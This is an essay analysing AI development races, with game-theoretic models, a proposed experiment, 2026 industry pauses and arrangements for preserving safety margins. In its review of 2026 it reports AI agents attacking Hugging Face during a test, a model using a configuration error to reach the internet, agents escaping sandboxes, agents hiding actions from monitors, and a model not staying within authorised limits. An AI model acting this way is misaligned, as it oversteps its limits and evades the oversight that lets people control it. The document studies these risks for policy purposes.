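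The same paper includes simulations that mix fast agents with slow ones and patient agents with impatient ones. These come closer to unequal compute and patience among developers, but the discussion is mostly about the beam.

### The experiment that is missing

The table compares the experiments on the features that matter for the question of unequal developers under weak enforcement.

| Experiment | Was the loss shared? | Did the researchers assign inequality? | Was play repeated? | Was a rule only partly enforced? |
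|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domingos and Han (people) | No, each winner's risk was private | No, gaps came from play | Yes | No rule |
| Pham and colleagues (language models) | No, each winner's risk was private | No, gaps came from play | Yes | No rule |
| Hackett and colleagues (people) | Yes, through a common resource | Yes, in capacity | Yes | Tested talk, not inspection |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (language models) | Yes, through a common reserve | No | Yes | No rule |
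| Perolat and colleagues (learning programs) | Yes, through a common resource | Yes, in the power to exclude others | Yes | No rule |

None of them combines all four features. Researchers could do so by changing the race in Domingos and Han's experiment, as in the example below. Its numbers would need to be tested in a trial run.

Suppose a safety threshold starts two steps ahead of both companies and rises one step each round. A Safe choice still moves a company one step, so if both companies always choose Safe, they stay two steps below the threshold. If the leading company finishes above the threshold, each step above it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies' earnings. The prize and the per-round pay stay the same.

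In the equal pairs, each company moves 1.5 steps when it chooses Unsafe. In the unequal pairs, one company moves 1.75 steps and the other 1.25, so the pair's combined capacity is the same. A computer randomly assigns which player gets the faster company, so a company's speed does not depend on its player's willingness to take risks.

A common rule requires both companies to choose Safe in every round, and a player learns of a rival's breach only if an inspector finds it. Inspectors catch every Unsafe choice in half of the pairs and a quarter of Unsafe choices in the rest. The fine is 80 units. In a nine-round race against a Safe rival, one Unsafe choice would raise a player's earnings from 59 to about 110 before any fine. If inspection were certain, the fine would reduce that to about 30, so the player would lose by breaking the rule. With a 25 percent chance of inspection, the player could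 expect about 90 and would gain by breaking it.

A company has more trouble catching up after a breach if the company that broke the rule is faster. When both companies are equally fast, the other company can restore the tie with one Unsafe choice, with expected fines of 20 units. When the faster company in an unequal pair breaks the rule once, the slower one needs three Unsafe choices to draw level, and the expected fines of 60 units exceed what it would gain.

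The models disagree about what should happen next if the slower player gives up. The single-race models suggest that the faster player can stop after one breach and leave most of the margin intact. But in Fudenberg and Koh's continuing race, a faster player who fears no retaliation may keep going. The researchers could test whether the finishing line explains the difference by running a second version that pays players for each step of progress instead of awarding a prize.

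To measure over-use, the researchers need a further group in which one person runs both companies and keeps both sets of earnings. The difference between how these people and the pairs behave is the over-use that comes from deciding separately. Counting how often pairs cross the threshold would not be enough, because a faster company that always chose Unsafe would cross it in the third round, while an equal pair making the same choices would not cross it until the fifth.

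The experiment would mainly test whether inequality increases over-use more when inspection is patchy than when it is certain. Suppose that under certain inspection 30 percent of both equal and unequal pairs crossed the threshold, and that under patchy inspection 50 percent of equal pairs and 70 percent of unequal pairs did. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 173 pairs in each of the four conditions. That is 692 pairs, about four times as many as in the main regressions of Domingos and Han, and the researchers would also need to recruit the people who run both companies.

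These conditions would test unequal capacity alone. To test position, the researchers could give both companies the same speed and start one of them a step ahead. To test stakes, they could start one player with a larger sum of money that only a disaster would take away.

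## Compare the predictions with what AI companies have done

Nobody can run that experiment on real AI companies, but several of them slowed down or postponed work in 2026, and the dates allow a rough check of the models' predictions. The check requires measuring who was ahead at each point, which public data show fairly well, and how much each company was doing for safety, which they show much less well.

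### Who leads, and by how much

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, so it is closer than any single test to the one number that the models use for capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, topped the index with 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 164.

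Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. A lead that small is also within the uncertainty of many scores. For example, the 90 percent range for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier leader, is almost five points wide.

The leading company in September also depended on the task. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The pattern was similar in November, when *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields but found it weak at software engineering. A company can therefore be behind overall but ahead in the skill that probably does most to speed up AI research. Two such rivals may both think they are leading, or both think they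 are following, which a model with a single capability gap, *G*, cannot represent.

The top-ranked model changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes in first place on Epoch AI's index since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's was just over three months. In some of the 17 changes, a company overtook its own earlier model. Globaia, a dashboard that uses the same data, counts 12 changes from one lab to another. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place by one point, which ProPakistani reported as Anthropic's first lead since 2024. Three months later, OpenAI was back in first place.

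The gaps look larger further down the field.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Best OpenAI and Anthropic models, September 2026 | 2 points |
| Best closed and open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 8 points, or 4 months |
| Best American and Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Compute of the largest and smallest of five American labs, December 2025 | 2.8 to 1 |

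Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. Epoch AI measures how far these models lag by how long ago a closed model was equally capable. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap should take about seven months to close, not four, so converting points into time gives only a rough answer. Epoch AI also reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

No single company's lead is thus secure, but membership of the leading group is fairly stable. Anthropic and OpenAI took turns at the top for much of 2026, with Google close behind. In September, The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* described Google as having fallen behind both. By 18 November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third on a different index with 61 points, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release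 cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Fable 5.2 had scored 65 on that index a few days earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Greater capacity has not produced a lasting lead. OpenAI had the most compute of the five labs in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, but it lost first place in June. Models that assume a wide, lasting gap therefore describe the leading group and the rest better than they describe OpenAI and Anthropic.

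These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. The frontier, *A*, also includes systems that a developer has built but not released, so a company that holds back a strong model will look weaker than it is.

### What counts as safety effort

The most useful figures would be the shares of staff and compute that each company gives to safety, but outsiders have only fragments of these. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment. Calculating a share from that would require knowing how many people worked on safety before and how many still work on capability. Outsiders know even less about compute, because Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending has no separate line for safety.

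Testing time is hard to interpret even when a company reveals it. A model may spend three months in testing because its developer is careful or because the early tests went badly. Only the company knows when training finished, so an outsider can't tell when the testing period began.

Outside evaluations are easier to count. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* notes that the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it. The number of evaluators doesn't show how much they could see or whether a bad result would have stopped the release. Outside evaluations can also make an open company look worse than a secretive one, because a company that refuses them has no bad results to report. In October METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's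 internal system. One would have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies. The summer edition, published in July, gave no company an overall grade above C+. The grades by domain are more informative. In "existential safety", or preparation for the most extreme dangers, no company got more than a D+ and six failed. The best grade for information sharing was a B+.

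Information sharing accounts for ten of the index's 37 indicators and existential safety for four, so a company can probably improve its grade by publishing more without making its systems safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The scores also do not measure what a company gives up for safety, which is what the theoretical models predict.

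With those reservations, the index can stand beside capability.

| Company | Best model's rank, November 2026 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First or second | First (C+, 2.66) |
| OpenAI | First or second | Second (C, 2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Third | Third (C, 2.01) |
| Meta | Lower | Fourth |
| xAI | Lower | Seventh (F) |
| DeepSeek | Lower | Eighth (F) |
| Mistral | Lower | Ninth (F) |

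The three companies with the most capable models also have the three best safety grades. If capability and safety were unrelated, the same three of the nine companies would top both lists only once in 84 times, so the association is probably real. It could arise because being ahead makes companies careful, as the models of a single race predict, because rich companies can afford both better models and more safety staff, or because experts give higher grades to companies that publish more. Safety could also improve capability. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei describes how job candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and good recruits help build good models.

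Comparing companies within the leading group provides almost no evidence about the predictions. Two rankings of three companies will match perfectly by chance one time in six, and the top two companies trade places in capability every few weeks.

Following companies over time helps a little. Since the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI (listed by Epoch AI as SpaceXAI) dropped from fourth to seventh. Both were behind the leading group, so being behind can't by itself explain why their rankings moved in opposite directions.

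Monthly figures would add less information than the same number of independent figures, because safety budgets change slowly. If someone recorded the safety share of five labs every month for a year, and each lab's share had a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next, the 60 figures would hold about as much information on the labs' averages as seven independent ones.

### Promises that depend on rivals

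The companies' written policies are also evidence, because some state how the company's restraint depends on its competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

Anthropic's policy refers most directly to the capability gap. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

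Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more general, stating that whether the company adopts the measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

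Anthropic's condition turns the prediction of the single-race models into a policy. But the gap between the top developers is usually small. With a lead of seven weeks, either Anthropic or OpenAI could reasonably say that it had no significant lead. If every developer adopted this condition, a close race would release all of them from the duty to pause.

Anthropic's promise applies only if it is well ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a continuing race, waiting is least attractive to the leader when the gap is wide. If their model is right, Anthropic would have the strongest reason to revise the promise when it applies.

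OpenAI's clause raises a different problem, because a single careless rival can activate it. This resembles Polborn's model, in which the developer that most wants to win determines how loose everyone's restrictions become. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the effect, but each adjustment could still give a third company grounds for its own. Google DeepMind's clause fits a stag hunt. It does no harm if all the developers expect the others to adopt strong measures, but otherwise it gives each a written reason to delay its own.

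None of this shows how the companies would act under pressure. A policy that a company can rewrite is weak evidence of its intentions, and the companies' actions in 2026 did not match these clauses very closely.

### From Mythos to the summer pauses

The best example of a leader giving up some of its lead is Anthropic's decision to hold its Mythos model back from general release between February and June. In October, Amodei wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", a remark quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*.

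Anthropic's partners used some of that time for defence. Mythos could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and they used it to find and fix bugs before the public had access to it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The figures don't show how many of these vulnerabilities were fixed or how many Mythos found. Even so, this is the closest thing in the record to a developer holding back while others raised the safety threshold, *X*.

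Anthropic still had the model while it held back the release, so the frontier did not retreat and *A* did not fall. Nothing in the public record shows that its capability research slowed. Holding back did weaken its competitive position. When Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index in June, OpenAI's best model was one point behind.

In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks in August, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic, which had found breaches by its own models in earlier tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

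Employees had also begun to press for restraint. By 28 July, 1,134 people at frontier AI companies had signed a public statement in favour of pacing, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In August, Siegler compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). But the companies, as Siegler acknowledges, had no formal agreement to slow down, which is an important difference.

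Incidents explain the summer pauses better than the capability gap does. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work within weeks of discovering what their systems had done, and the race between them was close before and after.

### The autumn pledges and pauses

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI systems had started to speed up the building of their successors, and a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He thought such a group might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

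The essay proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

OpenAI had taken the lead on Epoch AI's index earlier that month, and a cynic could point out that the company in second place gains most from a general slowdown. But OpenAI led by only two points, and Anthropic was still ahead in software engineering. The one step Anthropic took alone also gave it no obvious advantage over OpenAI.

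OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too. This is the clearest example in 2026 of one developer responding to another's restraint with its own, as people tended to do in Domingos and Han's experiment. The promise required little sacrifice, though, since admitting evaluators does not oblige a company to slow down. Later accounts suggest the promise has shrunk. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but are not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

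Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and said Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Meta was behind the leading group, so if only the frontier matters, its delay preserved none of the shared margin, though it may have prevented harm from the model itself. The delay also counts against the idea that followers always reduce safety work to catch up.

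About a week after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environment in which it keeps models.

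OpenAI was marginally ahead when it stopped, so the pause is compatible with a leader using its slack. But the incident and the repairs explain when the pause began and ended. OpenAI did not wait for a rival to reciprocate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during the pause, though it must have prepared that release much earlier.

The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The decision therefore delayed OpenAI by some weeks, during which Google and Anthropic both released new flagship models.

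The White House accord came on 29 September. According to Amodei's later essay, it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. As Gan observed, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. It therefore provides little evidence about how unequal developers behave under a partly enforced limit.

### The delay of November

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier model is the restraint that is hardest to attribute to an incident. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model most of its abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

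Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but they did not announce a matching delay.

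Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also promised to wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Anthropic had no lead that would obviously count as significant under its own policy. It still held back, although the lead condition did not require it to.

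A commercial explanation is also possible. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, and a reputation for caution may appeal to investors and legislators. The timing is partial evidence against this explanation, because Anthropic made the choice before both the listing and the essay. However, it surely knew by then that a listing was near. Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. It listed the decision among its risks and warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors.

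A more basic objection, from Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining starts. The author accepts that something probably moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to hold back in return has little more evidence than the public does, and the models of late detection predict that pacing will fail in that situation.

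The next table compares the length of each act of restraint with the frontier's growth over the same time, using Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

| Restraint | Company's position | Length | Growth of the frontier in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Several months ahead, by its own account | About 4 months | 4.7 points |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models | Ahead by about 2 points | 11 days | 0.4 points |
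| Anthropic postpones pretraining | Roughly level | At least 6 weeks | 1.6 points |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | Applies whenever it advances the frontier | 14 days per model | 0.5 points |

The last column is a rough upper limit on the ground lost, since other work continued each time. By this measure, there was much less restraint in the autumn than in the spring. Even so, a loss of 1.6 points is not trivial when the top two companies are only two points apart.

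### Which predictions fit

Models of a single race predict that a wider lead brings more care. Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits this prediction, because the company with the largest lead held back the longest. The original model by Armstrong and colleagues also predicts that developers who are level take no precautions, but Anthropic contradicted this by postponing pretraining when it was practically level with OpenAI. Later versions of the model, in which luck helps decide the winner or rivals do not greatly fear each other's success, allow for this behaviour.

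Fudenberg and Koh's model is harder to test. It predicts that when the danger is between two levels, a leader that is far ahead will keep racing, while tied firms could pace together. The Mythos case looks like a counterexample, but it may not be one, because the leader in the model waits whatever the size of its lead if the hazard is high enough, and nobody knows how high the hazard is. Mythos is also an imperfect test because Anthropic withheld a release, whereas the leader in the model stops developing. The events of the autumn fit the model's account of close rivals somewhat better, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back for short periods and both said they wanted a common limit. But neither company had made its pause conditional on the other's, so the pauses did not involve the mutual threats and promises that sustain pacing in the model.

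The followers' actions don't clearly confirm or contradict the predictions. After falling behind, Google released four models in seven weeks, as one would expect of a follower that sees its rivals hesitate. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, presents the last of them as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Fast releases don't show that Google cut its testing, and much of the work must have been done before its rivals paused. Meta delayed a model and improved its safety grade, while xAI's grade got worse. None of this resembles the desperate gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model, but a follower that was skipping safety tests would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

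The models released so far give no sign that the frontier has slowed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) shows Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all releasing flagships within ten days of each other in November. Globaia's dashboard puts the frontier at 174 on Epoch AI's index, up from 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September. An eight-point rise usually takes about seven months, but the speed of this one is uncertain because the dashboard has no date and Epoch AI revises its scores. Little can be learned from these figures yet about the autumn's pauses, which affect models that would come out in 2027.

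The companies' conduct does not establish that unequal capability makes developers use up the shared margin faster. It does make it unlikely that a close race leaves no room for restraint. It also suggests that over a few months an incident can matter more than the capability gap. Most of the models leave out incidents because they treat the hazard as known.

### Data that would separate the explanations

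To separate the effect of inequality from that of company culture, researchers would need to observe the same company at different capability gaps. Culture changes slowly, so if Anthropic's safety effort over two or three years rose and fell with its lead, culture would be a poor explanation. Researchers would need to know when each company finished training a model, when it first used the model internally, how long it tested the model, and what share of its compute went to safety. Embedded evaluators could collect most of this if they had the access that the companies promised. They might publish the figures a year late to protect commercial secrets.

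The effect of incidents is harder to measure. Comparing companies that have just had an incident with companies that haven't would understate the effect to the extent that the other companies also responded, and Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. Records of smaller incidents that stayed private for some months would be more useful, because at first those incidents could affect only the company that knew of them.

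A new law is useful for this comparison because it applies to many developers on the same day. If they all increased their testing when it took effect, the law would be the likely cause, but it would not explain any remaining differences between them. Unequal capability might then affect which developers did more than the law required.

The best evidence on the effect of inequality itself would come from a change in compute that had nothing to do with safety. Suppose a power failure delayed one lab's new data centre by six months and cut its planned compute by a fifth, while its rival's plans stayed the same. The balance of capacity would change, but culture, law and the record of incidents would stay much the same. If the delayed lab then shortened its tests, this would support the view that falling behind makes developers less careful. The rival's response would be at least as interesting,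 because the models make different predictions about whether it would use its new lead for safety or carry on as before. One such case would prove little, but data centres are late often enough that researchers could collect several.

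## Compare the arrangements that could protect the shared margin

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026, although no arrangement rewarded them for it. Researchers have proposed several arrangements that would reward slowing down, but those that work for close rivals may fail when one developer is far ahead.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader can share knowledge with its follower in exchange for the follower staying out of a dangerous race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models this trade between two states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

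In each period of the model, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs money, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that hurts both states. Every discovery has everyday uses. One discovery, though nobody knows which, will be a breakthrough that gives its discoverer a lasting advantage.

Under the pact, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both race from then on. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the follower gets new technology without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent because only one state is experimenting.

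Each state compares this bargain with its prospects in a race. In one of the draft's examples, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and each advance of the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. Winning is then worth 1 in every later period, and losing is worth −4. The follower's chances in the table are calculated from these numbers.

| Discoveries the follower is behind | Its chance of winning a race | Who would break the pact |
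|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | The follower |
| 2 | 24% | Neither |
| 3 | 17% | The leader |

A follower one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. When the follower is three behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather race than share. The pact therefore works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

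The effect depends on the rewards. If the penalty for losing were 1 instead of 4, the follower would accept the pact however far behind it was, but the leader would always refuse because it would have less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain possible. When discoveries have little everyday value, a large enough gap always prevents a race because a distant follower gains too little from research, but when their everyday value is high, no gap is large enough to prevent one.

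The pact addresses unequal position but not unequal capacity, because both states in the model make discoveries at the same rate. A follower with much less compute would be a weaker threat from the same distance, and would probably have to be closer before the leader agreed to share.

Paying the follower in cash can fail where sharing technology works. Under a cash deal, the gap keeps growing until the follower is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can then stop paying. A follower that expects this will start racing before it happens. The leader expects that too, so the deal never starts. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

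Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can survive without perfect monitoring. In one version, the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research. The follower can't benefit from its secret discoveries until it uses them openly, and an accident would expose the research. Cheating may therefore not be worthwhile, especially if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely. In another version, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. This pact can end through bad luck, because a leader with nothing to share looks the same as one that is cheating. Both versions work only under some conditions, and in each, only one side is unable to observe the other.

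Such a pact may do little for the shared margin. In the model, the leader keeps researching at full speed. If only the frontier matters, the pact makes the margin last longer only when the leader uses its security to slow down. The pact helps more if every developer's excess adds to the danger, but even then the shared technology could help the follower build something dangerous. Stafford and Trager cite some studies that found countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

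### One limit for every lab

A common rule would slow all the developers together. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan simulates three labs during a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab's compute doubles every six months, and better AI makes research faster. The hazard rises with capability and the speed of progress, but each year of safety research at the normal rate cuts it by almost two-thirds. A lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research throughout the takeoff. A disaster at any lab ruins all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times that business. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by 2.5.

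The table compares three cases. Its second column shows how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard (the monthly hazard summed over the takeoff) for the labs to accept it.

| | Reduction needed | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, prize awarded by lottery | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
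| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under a common rule, a month's delay costs the labs only 0.25 percent of the value of their later profits, through discounting. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates (the hazard externality), so it needs three times the reduction in hazard to justify the delay. The contest for the prize raises the required reduction by a further 0.075, because a month's delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning.

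The contest between labs and each lab's failure to count all the hazard from its own research multiply each other, so the share due to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counted all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest would close only 39 percent.

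These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of disaster come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

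The 69 months also depend on compute continuing to double. By the end, each lab would have about 2,900 times as much compute as it started with, and 0.06 percent of that is more than three times the research compute a racing lab had at the beginning. But a lab doing almost no capability research might not buy so many chips. A less extreme rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would leave a 47 percent chance of disaster.

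Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the common rule. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, because they still compete with each other and create most of the hazard. The chance of disaster falls to 57 percent, achieving 27 percent of the improvement the common rule would bring.

### What identical labs leave out

Gan's three labs have identical compute, technology and stakes, so the difference between 18 and 69 months measures the effect of deciding separately. It does not show whether unequal labs would race faster. Gan notes that visible leads and unequal limits could change the results.

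The prize formula can be partly extended to unequal labs. Suppose one lab is a year ahead of two level rivals, which raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 percent. Speeding up by a month would then raise the leader's expected winnings, including the business it keeps, by about 2.1 percent and each follower's by 2.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for each of three level labs. A lead therefore slightly weakens every lab's reason to hurry here. But this calculation ignores the lead's effect on the hazard, and with a much larger prize the followers would have more reason to hurry than if all three labs were level.

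Gan also considers labs that publish all their capability findings immediately. These labs share one frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too, because when one of three labs does more research, it brings the arrival date forward by a third as much as if all three had, and adds a third as much hazard. Each lab therefore weighs benefits and harms in the same proportion as the three would together, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule.

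Full publication removes the labs' unequal positions, while a technology-sharing pact preserves them. Full publication would fail if labs delayed publishing or kept some research private, because either would restore some of the competition. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the simulation doesn't include. A leader has the most to lose by publishing, so full publication seems easiest to agree on when the gap is small.

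### Sharing the prize

Another way to weaken the contest is to make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity. If the winner gives some of its prize to causes that its rivals also value, the rivals mind losing less. This lowers enmity, so the leader can invest more in safety with the same capability gap.

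For example, if enmity is 0.5 and firms value money given to these causes 80 percent as much as money they keep, the paper's formulas give the smallest pledge that makes the leader fully safe.

| Capability gap | Safety without a clause | Pledge needed for full safety | Leader's payoff without the clause | Leader's payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 83% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
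| 0.2 | 0.4 | 65% | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 24% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 1 | 1 |

At a gap of 0.2, the leader more than doubles its expected payoff by pledging 65 percent of the prize, because it no longer risks losing everything in a disaster. The pledge is most useful in a close race. A leader that is 0.5 or more ahead is already fully safe, so any pledge would reduce its payoff.

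The clause can take effect only once every competitor has joined, to stop firms from waiting for others to sign. Making the winner pay is harder, because a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. If its rivals expected this, the promise would not reassure them.

Gan's simulation gives some support to prize-sharing. When the prize falls from half to a quarter of the industry's final value, and the contest stays equally sensitive to speed, the chance of disaster in a race drops from 75 to 49 percent. But a clause that shares only extreme profits would not change what a developer earns from ordinary improvements, so it suits a race for one large prize better than the continuing business that Fudenberg and Koh model.

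### Cheaper compute for the follower

Governments and cloud companies can change developers' capacity by changing the price they pay for compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can make the system harder to keep safe.

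The effect of a price that applies to everyone depends on how strongly safety responds to safety compute (α), how strongly performance responds to performance compute (β), and how strongly better performance reduces safety (θ). Raising the price makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1. Cheaper compute lets it double its spending on both performance and safety. If θ is 1.5, its odds fall to about 3.4 to 1, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 4.8 to 1.

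A small subsidy for one developer can reduce safety by intensifying competition, but a very large one leaves rivals unable to compete, so the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety. As the price it pays for compute approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent.

Jensen and colleagues then ask which of two unequally productive developers a government should help. If better performance makes safety much harder, which they think is more likely, helping the less productive developer narrows the gap between them and gives both a reason to cut corners on safety. Giving that developer cheaper compute can therefore remove a gap that had protected safety. If performance and safety conflict very little, helping the less productive developer is the better choice.

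Their model covers a single contest, but a continuing race gives a reason to expect the opposite. In the earlier illustration, two firms with equal compute could pace together at a much lower hazard than two unequal ones, so a subsidy that equalised their speeds could make an agreement possible. Making the subsidy conditional on joining that agreement would be safer, much as the gift of boats to the smaller fisher worked only because it came with a share of the later catch.

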